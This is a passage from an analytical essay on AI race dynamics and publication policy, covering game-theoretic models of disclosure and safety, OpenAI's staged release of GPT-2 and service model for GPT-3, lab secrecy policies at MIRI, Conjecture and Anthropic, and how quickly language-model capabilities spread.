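Even where openness raises the chance of disaster, the increase may be small. The 2013 formulas describe the extreme case in which the slightest edge wins. For the same enmity and range, they give a chance of disaster of about 49.5 per cent whether capabilities are private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have made no difference. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take. If AI develops in the same way, announcing capabilities would be fairly safe early on and more dangerous near the end. Sutskever's schedule of growing secrecy is similar, although he was talking about sharing the science itself, not announcing capabilities. A schedule based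 on *m* would be hard to follow because nobody has a way to measure *m* for AI, and the researchers admit that it is difficult to quantify.

The historical cases in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper are suggestive at best. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and a space race followed. In the missile race, the Soviet Union boasted about its arsenal but offered no proof. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the Soviets encouraged the Air Force's false belief, and the paper's model doesn't allow for bluffing. The model also takes what each competitor knows as given, while a real lab chooses what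 to announce and can do so without its rivals doing the same.

Experimental evidence is also limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that participants would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but participants did not. A later exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that they were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it, and when they were behind.

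If that finding holds up, telling a lab that it is losing could make it less careful. However, the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment also didn't test secrecy, because players always saw the state of the race. In addition, an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it.

### Cheaper safety and more than one winner

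The model so far assumes a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Suppose instead that each unit of safety slows a lab by *k* units of speed. The follower then has to give up Δ/*k* of safety to catch up, and the same steps as before give the leader a safety level of Δ/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1. In the worked example, publishing a safety technique that halves *k* would raise safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cut the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. If the lab also published the method that halves its lead, the two effects would cancel out and safety would stay at 0.4. These results fit Bostrom's case for openness about safety techniques.

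*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) replaces the one-for-one trade-off with a model in which labs divide their computing power between customers, safety and research on stronger models. If a lab cuts the share it uses for research from 50 to 25 per cent, an 18-month takeoff lengthens to only about 22 months, because the lab's stock of computers keeps growing. Safety knowledge also builds up, and a year of safety work at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. These numbers come from assumptions and from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates.

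The loser can also cause a disaster, for instance in its own tests. When Emery-Xu and colleagues included the losing side's safety in the risk of disaster, risk rose in all three information cases, because each side got less of the benefit of its own precautions and so took fewer. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They found that above a certain number of firms, the firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them, and that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. If publishing methods lets new firms enter, it could cause the same shift without changing the gap between the two leaders.

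A longer lead isn't always safer, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between states, supports the 2013 result in some conditions. It finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile. In that case, helping the laggard could make the race safer.

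### Agreements to slow down

Teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react to each other afterwards. This matters a great deal for whether to reveal capabilities, because rivals who have agreed to slow down need some way to check that the others are doing so.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms earn profits until a disaster ends those profits, so neither wins outright. Profits grow at rate *α* with a firm's own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. The firms can keep to the pace of safety research only if the danger of racing, expressed as a single hazard rate, is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). It remains an equilibrium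 for both firms to race until the hazard rate exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, those thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is 0.9, either racing or restraint can persist, and a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead. The firms can sustain restraint by threatening to race if either one speeds up.

Secrecy weakens that threat. If a new model stays inside the firm for a time *L* before the rival sees it, a firm that cheats can build up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With *g* at 0.5 and a six-month delay, the lead is three months of work at full speed. When the danger is low, no amount of disclosure can sustain restraint. In the middle range, the firms can hold back only if the delay is short enough, and when the danger is very high, they can hold back at any delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before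 release, perhaps through an outside evaluator who works inside the lab.

This is close to the opposite of the 2013 warning because teams can now respond to each other. A team that decides only once how careful to be has a reason to cut corners when it learns that its rival is close, but the same information makes cheating less attractive when teams can watch each other and retaliate.

But faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only once, permanently, and that suspect their rival might never stop. A firm that can quickly see that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and restore it only if detection becomes faster still.

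The argument for restraint also depends on the danger influencing each firm's choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes that it does. In its model, the catastrophe harms both sides no matter who deploys first, so it does not affect the choice between deploying now and waiting, and even a huge potential loss does not stop the race.

Sharing methods can be part of a deal. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. A single number for the lead can't represent this trade, because the leader accepts a smaller lead in one area in exchange for safety in another.

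### If every lab published everything

Gan's model also covers the case in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. This slows the labs to the pace they would choose together. With three labs, a takeoff that would take 18 months in a race takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 4 per cent. In the 2013 model, by contrast, when no lab has a lead, the labs take no safety precautions and disaster is certain.

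The results differ because a tied team in the 2013 model can still get ahead by dropping its precautions. Under Gan's ideal openness, no lab can get ahead, since its rivals have each discovery as soon as it does. Each lab also takes full account of the danger it adds, because its research moves every lab forward. But Gan holds the amount of safety work fixed, so labs in this model can't skimp on safety to get ahead the way teams in the 2013 model can.

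Gan points out that, in practice, labs release work after a delay and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. If a lab releases last year's method but keeps this year's private, its competitors get closer, but they all still have a reason to try to get ahead. This is much closer to the worked example, where the lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1, than to a world in which nobody can lead.

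## 2019 to 2020: GPT-2 and the test of staged release

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's publishing clause within a year of writing it. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text), and declined to release the full version. Over the next nine months it published larger and larger versions while it and its research partners looked for signs of harm, an approach called staged release.

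### What OpenAI withheld

The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a user's opening sentence for a page or more in the same style. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

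OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It released a technical paper, code for generating text and a version with 124 million parameters, less than a tenth of the full size.

In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI withheld the data hazard but published the idea. It explained that GPT-2 was an earlier model scaled up more than tenfold, and that it expected further gains from more computing power and data. This information may have been more useful to a rival lab than the weights. OpenAI argued that the techniques were so central to AI research that controlling them would slow down the whole field. It knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many organisations would do so at first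 and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

In February 2019, OpenAI had no public schedule for releasing the rest of GPT-2 and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release in May.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Also released |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A large set of sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data |
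| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) explained that the pauses between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. From May 2019, OpenAI also gave selected partners the larger versions before releasing them to the public.

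Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed news articles written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of readers in one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from The New York Times. A person had chosen which samples to show, as someone running a disinformation campaign might, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's output.

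The Cornell team also compared the different sizes. On a ten-point credibility scale, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI thought the last increase was small and became more inclined to release the full model. That increase, 0.19, was measured against the version published in August. The increase over the version published in May was 0.84. A lab that compares each release only with the previous one could miss a large total increase made up of small ones.

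In a study of extremism, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on material from four ideologies (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism) and found that it could then write propaganda for each.

OpenAI also developed a program to detect GPT-2's text as a defence. It recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the program to be used alone. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use might need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy must be this high when people write most of the text being checked. Suppose GPT-2 writes 10,000 of a million posts, and a detector classifies 95 per cent of both GPT-2's posts and human posts correctly. It catches 9,500 of GPT-2's posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts are human. At 99.9 per cent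 accuracy, it wrongly flags 990 posts, and about nine in ten flagged posts are GPT-2's.

OpenAI released the detector in November, although it acknowledged that the release would help people evade detection. It also published the full model partly to improve detection, since detectors were more accurate and robust when trained on text from larger models.

By then OpenAI had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but it had found no instances of misuse and no sign of anyone writing code to misuse the model. This is weak evidence that the full model was safe, because OpenAI couldn't know about every threat, as it conceded, and the public had only the smaller versions for most of the period. The findings also don't show whether the delay prevented harm or the model was never very dangerous.

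### The replications

Other groups caught up during OpenAI's staged release. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a model the same size as the largest GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. This excludes the largest expense, the use of Google's specialised processors, which Google provided for free. He had to guess at details that OpenAI had not published, such as how it varied the learning rate during training.

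Leahy planned to release his weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He then changed his mind, as Solaiman and colleagues noted. In a follow-up post, he explained that the decision was about more than GPT-2. He argued that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed shared safety norms before then.

Several organisations also held back. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI software, decided against releasing the large GPT-2. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, to match what was already public. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that generates fake news, to study how to detect such text, and at first withheld its largest versions. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups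 that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. It concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

Before the month was over, two master's students at Brown University published a replication of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that the students had no previous experience with language models and had adapted Grover's published code. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google again provided it. On most of the datasets they tried, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They argued that withholding GPT-2 could work only if the model was hard to replicate, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They had also tried several times, without success, to ask GPT-2's developers about technical details.

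The replication lag, the time between one lab's result and another group's equivalent, was therefore about six months for a public model and perhaps four for Leahy's private one. Falling costs would have made the secret harder to keep anyway. By 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had written software that could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024).

These events fit the unilateralist's curse well. At least five groups had the means to publish, and most chose not to, but one team's decision was enough to make a full-size model available to everyone. OpenAI still waited until November to release its own full model. Other labs had released larger language models by then, so the delay had become mostly practice. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give the field a "test case of a full staged release process".

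### Publicity or practice

Many researchers had doubted OpenAI's motives from the start. Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype, according to *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019). Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, complained on Twitter that OpenAI was spreading fear and hindering reproducible science.

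The complaint about science had some merit. OpenAI had picked its published samples by hand, and although it believed they were fairly representative, outsiders could not run the full model to check. In May it released about 250,000 samples for each model and setting. Other researchers could then judge the typical quality of the output, but they still couldn't test how the full model behaved after further training. OpenAI also chose which partners received the larger versions, so people who wanted to study the model's risks depended on the company for access.

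It is harder to say whether OpenAI was seeking publicity, but its announcement did draw attention to the misuse it feared, which is an attention hazard. Journalists were still calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" in November, as in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), though OpenAI had not used that phrase in its February announcement.

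OpenAI wanted to prevent misuse, but it also wanted AI researchers to debate how they should publish risky work, so it could not keep GPT-2 secret. It described its decision as an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected safety concerns to grow with later systems and thought the field would eventually have to deal with them. OpenAI later released the full model for free, which suggests that it had not withheld GPT-2 in order to sell it. Still, it benefited from the attention. In March 2019, a month after the announcement, OpenAI said it would set up a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money.

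### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker privately and wait for a fix before publishing. Critics used the same comparison against OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, pointed out that the wait in computer security is often only about a month. Rowan Zellers, who worked on Grover, argued that attackers could easily build their own models and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first said OpenAI had no reason to wait because such models were not dangerous, but when his own team later published a model in full, he said the dangers were a reason to publish.

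In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that comparing the publication of AI research to the disclosure of software flaws could mislead, because publishing a software flaw helps defenders unusually often. They proposed a framework for deciding whether a publication will do more to help people who want to cause harm or people who want to prevent it.

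The gain to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who falls into that zone depends on what the lab publishes. A new scientific insight is most useful to strong research groups that had narrowly missed it. Code is more useful to less skilled people, and weights to people who can't afford to train a model. By this reasoning, withholding GPT-2's weights would have done little to stop a government with its own AI researchers but would have hindered a small-time spammer.

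Defenders also gain little from a publication if they already know about the threat or could have discovered the result themselves. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers, so it may not need another lab's paper to recognise fake posts. If defenders do learn something new, the benefit depends on how many of them will work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how easily they can put it into use.

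There are mostly good reasons to publish software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might also have found the flaw on their own, so they gain less from reading about it.

Physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace master-key systems one building at a time, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, because a centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help anyone protect against a nuclear attack.

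Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be hard to fix because it exploits the way people deal with each other. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update can change. Researchers can respond to forged text by warning people to be more sceptical of what they read, but people who follow that advice may also stop believing true reports.

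Automatic detection of fakes is only a partial solution, because forgers can also test their work against a detector. Grover's developers found that when they removed the fake articles their detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A system for detecting fake voices might have to monitor ordinary telephone calls, which many people would not accept.

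Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it in "a significant fraction of cases". They did not measure the factors in their framework. They also left out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, scientific progress and the public's ability to see what labs are working on. These benefits could make a paper worth publishing even if it made misuse somewhat more likely.

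Labs often justify publishing a risky result by saying that somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers to disregard this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible advice for anyone trying to establish a norm, because if every lab relies on the argument, every lab will publish. Without a norm, though, a lab that holds back alone may suffer the drawbacks of secrecy and prevent very little misuse.

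### Proposals for reviewing research

Some researchers had proposed such a norm before GPT-2. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors, suggested that researchers in areas of special concern assess the risks of their work before publication and then decide how much to release. Brundage and two of those co-authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement.

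Whittlestone and Ovadya set out five questions for the field to answer:

1. What are the options for releasing research?
2. When is each option appropriate?
3. What process should lead to the decision?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who should manage and pay for all this?

A lab has many options between full publication and silence, because it can vary what it releases, when and to whom. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that researchers already made such choices, often for practical or commercial reasons. Few published everything another team would need to replicate their work easily.

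Whittlestone and Ovadya also thought that much of the disagreement came from different beliefs about whether misuse is a greater danger than the concentration of power, whether holding research back prevents misuse, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Beliefs about timing matter a great deal for judging GPT-2's release. Someone who expected dangerous systems within a few years could support rehearsing staged release with a fairly harmless model, while someone who thought they were decades away would mostly see the harm to science. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted formal procedures partly so that labs could not use the risk of misuse "as an excuse for simply keeping research advances to themselves".

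For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. Of these, 59 per cent agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it (20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat).

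Zhang and colleagues found support for sharing methods as well as for review. When they asked what researchers must share every time, 84 per cent of respondents included a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 per cent included the trained model. The other 78 per cent may still have favoured sharing models, since they could also answer that researchers should share unless they had a very strong reason not to. On average, respondents wanted to encourage the sharing of code, data and models without requiring it. Only 17 per cent of the people contacted took part, and academics were more likely to reply than researchers in industry, though the two groups did not differ significantly on what researchers should share.

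OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 broadly matched these views, since the lab published its methods and delayed releasing the model. Conferences also began to consider harms. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the two conferences in the survey, required authors to submit statements about the impact of their work and rejected four papers on ethical grounds. But a conference can review only the papers that researchers send it, so these measures did not affect labs that chose not to submit.

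### GPT-3 as a service

OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with its next model. In May 2020 it published a paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June it announced a commercial service through which outsiders could use GPT-3, but it did not release the weights. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation. Giving people controlled access to a model without giving them its weights is called structured access. Brundage and his co-authors had discussed a similar arrangement in 2018 as a way to make a capability widely available while limiting abuse.

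Offering a model as a service gives a lab much more control than releasing it in stages. Once people had downloaded GPT-2, OpenAI could not take it back, so it had to predict the harm before each release. With GPT-3, it could start with a small group of approved users, monitor what they did, cut off those who used the model for spam or harassment, and widen access later. This works only if the lab notices the misuse and is willing to lose the customer.

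OpenAI said openly that selling access to GPT-3 would help pay for its research. It also said that few outsiders could have run such a large model themselves, and that a service made it easier to respond to misuse. Keeping the weights private served all of these aims, so we can't tell from the decision alone how much each one mattered. In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft, its main investor, an exclusive licence to GPT-3 that included access to the underlying model. OpenAI could reasonably have trusted Microsoft to prevent misuse, but the licence also made privileged access something OpenAI could sell.

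Academics had less access to GPT-3 than they had eventually received to GPT-2. They could send it questions but could not examine its weights, and OpenAI could change the terms or end their access. However, OpenAI had described GPT-3's design and training in its paper, and other groups soon used that information to build similar models.

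## 2018 to 2022: Withholding for safety and how fast results spread

Between 2018 and 2022, several organisations began to withhold ideas because they feared that their own research would bring AGI closer before anyone knew how to control it. OpenAI had published its ideas even when it kept a model's weights private.

### MIRI and the hazards of safety research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, studies how people could control AI more intelligent than themselves. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI's leader, Nate Soares (2018), explained the policy in *2018 Update*.

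MIRI was working on what Soares called "deconfusion", or making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He believed AI researchers were still confused about basic concepts such as optimization and needed clearer ones to build safe AI. But he couldn't predict whether clearer concepts would also help people build more powerful AI.

Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, which limits errors but doesn't speed up the calculation. He thought MIRI should spread results like that as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that can. Publishing results more like probability theory might speed up AI years later in ways nobody had foreseen. Soares could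 not tell in advance which kind of result he would get, so he favoured caution and potentially very long delays in publishing.

This argument leads to a different timetable from Sutskever's plan to share less as AI gets nearer. An abstract insight may take many years to affect engineering, so it is most dangerous if AGI is far away. Soares accepted that the danger would matter less if existing methods were already very close to producing AGI. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close.

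Some safety research has helped improve AI products much more quickly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the lab trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI do what people want. It also helped turn language models into useful chatbots such as ChatGPT, which brought in money for building stronger models. If its inventors had not published it, they would have been withholding both a safety technique and a valuable algorithmic secret.

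MIRI's other reasons were mostly about how its researchers worked. Some reported that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. The new policy let them have an idea first and judge its danger later. It also saved them from writing up half-formed thoughts that few outsiders would use. These are reasonable arguments for privacy, although the evidence for them was the researchers' own impressions.

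Soares expected the drawbacks to be "substantial". MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and outsiders working on the same problems would be unable to build on its results.

At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the research programme behind the policy had largely failed and would no longer be its main focus. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since Soares had described the work from the start as "blue sky" research. Because so little of the work was public, outsiders could not check whether it contained anything dangerous or learn much from what went wrong.

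### Conjecture and Anthropic

In July 2022, the London start-up Conjecture set out more detailed rules. Its head, Connor Leahy, had replicated GPT-2 as a student. The company's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) assigned each project to one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to share more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator must agree to make it private |
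| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture or another safety organisation | Everyone on the project must agree to publish, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and Conjecture assumes it can never take the information back |

Leahy served as coordinator, had access to every secret and private project, and could veto adding someone to a secret. Staff could tell colleagues only that they worked on secret projects. If asked directly, they were supposed to say that the policy prevented them from answering. Conjecture would dismiss anyone who intentionally leaked a secret, including executives.

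Conjecture justified the lists with the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 74 per cent. If the company instead has six secrets and tells each one to five different people, the chance that nothing leaks is still 21 per cent, because 30 people could still talk. But each secret now has a 77 per cent chance of being kept, and someone who talks can reveal only one of the six.

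The policy covered only information that might speed up AGI. Conjecture expected its own safety research to produce some of this information. Its examples of hazards included code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. Another example was the fact that Conjecture was using, or merely interested in, a technique someone else had already published. In Bostrom's terms, that would be an attention hazard.

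Conjecture said it was not using the policy to protect its reputation. It gave little guidance on how to judge whether an idea was dangerous. Any new project that could "conceivably" improve AI capabilities would start as a secret, and the company planned to write better guidelines after some months of experience.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, also held back work on capabilities. It wrote in a 2023 blog post that it rarely published such work because it did not want to speed up AI progress, as Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues note in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. It also said in the post that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Claude went on sale in March 2023, after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

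By not releasing Claude, Anthropic withheld both a product and a demonstration of what chatbots could do. It probably gave up a chance to launch the first widely popular chatbot, which makes its stated concern about speeding up AI more credible than if secrecy had been profitable. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so if an early Claude would have started the same rush of investment, Anthropic's restraint delayed that rush by little more than half a year.

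### How GPT-3 spread

Withholding a result can slow other labs only if they would not soon reach it themselves. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) is one of the most detailed studies of how long that takes. He examined nine language models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a similar design and at least 10^23 calculations in training. He spent about 500 hours on the research and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

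Seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but did not publish it until December 2021. For that year, outsiders judging by published models would have thought OpenAI's lead was much longer than it was.

A deliberate replication of GPT-3 took 23 months. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, which scored about 2 per cent lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Researchers could apply to download the weights. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy had helped to found, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but produced only a much smaller model.

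The lag for GPT-2 had been only about six months, and cost explains much of the difference. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, with a 90 per cent confidence range of $5 million to $33 million, compared with about $50,000 for the Brown students' model. Meta's run cost less than GPT-3's, at about $1.7 million, largely because it used newer and more efficient chips. Including experiments and failed attempts, the totals were about $49 million for OpenAI and $6 million for Meta.

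Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was access to computing power, followed by expertise. Data and algorithms were much less of a problem, partly because labs had published most of what a competitor needed. In every case he studied, the developers described the model's architecture and how they had trained it. We can therefore learn from GPT-3 how fast a result spreads when the method is public and the weights are not, but not how much longer the lag would have been if OpenAI had kept the method secret too.

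Cottier's estimates of what publication saved are rough. He thought that knowing all the settings for a training run, such as how fast the model should learn, saves a replicator about 8 per cent of the computing cost, with a range of 1 to 20 per cent. His *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had also released its training code, EleutherAI might have finished its model two months sooner and Meta two weeks sooner. By these estimates, secrecy about code delayed EleutherAI's volunteers more than it delayed Meta. The leading labs already had similar code of their own.

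Other companies helped smaller groups catch up. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* describes how the chip-maker Nvidia published its code for training large models, which Meta, EleutherAI and others then used. Nvidia had a commercial reason to share it, because people who train models buy chips. The cloud company CoreWeave, which wanted to test its new hardware, gave EleutherAI free computing, and French research agencies provided €3 million of computing for BLOOM, an open-weight model. Cottier called this a "diffusion cascade". A lab that keeps its model private can still lose its lead as others publish tools, data and smaller models.

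Rethink Priorities left staff leaks and espionage out of the study because they did not seem to have played a part so far. Cottier suspected, though, that friends at different labs sometimes shared information. A journalist also seems to have described the image generator DALL-E, or an early version of it, 11 months before OpenAI announced it. The security specialist Nova DasSarma couldn't think of a case of a stolen model when asked, but she pointed out that a victim might have kept the theft quiet.

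Labs also delayed papers. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back Gopher's for nine, both partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He thought the delays probably slowed other developers significantly, but did not estimate by how much. A senior member of OpenAI recalled the wait as nerve-racking, because it would have been very damaging if another lab had published first.

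### Papers and demonstrations

Google and DeepMind already had the computers, engineers and data to build something like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they lacked the conviction that a much larger language model would be so useful. His best guess is that GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019, told him that DeepMind had already started to build larger models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

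It isn't clear how GPT-3 had this effect. Cottier found that excitement surged after people posted examples from OpenAI's service on Twitter, not when the paper came out. He couldn't separate the paper's influence from that of the examples, or from what people at rival labs had heard privately. Competitors would have learned from the examples that the approach worked even if OpenAI had never published the paper.

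Other results spread through papers because anyone can follow them as instructions. In early 2020 OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more parameters, data and computing power. A lab could use them to estimate the benefit of a large model before paying for it. In March 2022 DeepMind published a correction in its paper on a model called Chinchilla, after finding that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier estimates that following the new formula cut the computing needed to match GPT-3 to about a third.

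Suppose a company has $5 million for a training run, but matching GPT-3 would cost $12 million under the old formula. If the company learns from the Chinchilla paper how to get the same performance for $4 million, it can go ahead. Google could have paid the $12 million in 2020, so it mattered more to Google to learn that the money would be well spent. A demonstration therefore has the most effect on competitors who have the money but doubt the approach, while a paper on efficiency helps those who were already convinced but couldn't pay. Wasil and colleagues suspect that the Chinchilla paper increased the number of groups able to develop powerful language models.

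Well-funded labs also used the Chinchilla formula to get more from their larger budgets, so the paper did not necessarily narrow the gap between large and small developers. Cottier ranked algorithmic insights as the most harmful thing to publish, ahead of data, models, tools and code. He was 70 per cent confident that the top three labs would become more closed about publishing. He listed competitive advantage, fear of misuse and the wish to avoid regulation among their incentives.

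His figures are best guesses based on a small set of similar models, and he warned that some could be wrong by a factor of ten. He favoured slowing the spread of AI, but he didn't exaggerate what secrecy about code or weights had achieved.

### The lag in 2026

By 2026, developers of open-weight models were much closer to the leading labs than Meta had been to OpenAI in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three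 months.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, whose questions developers can't see.

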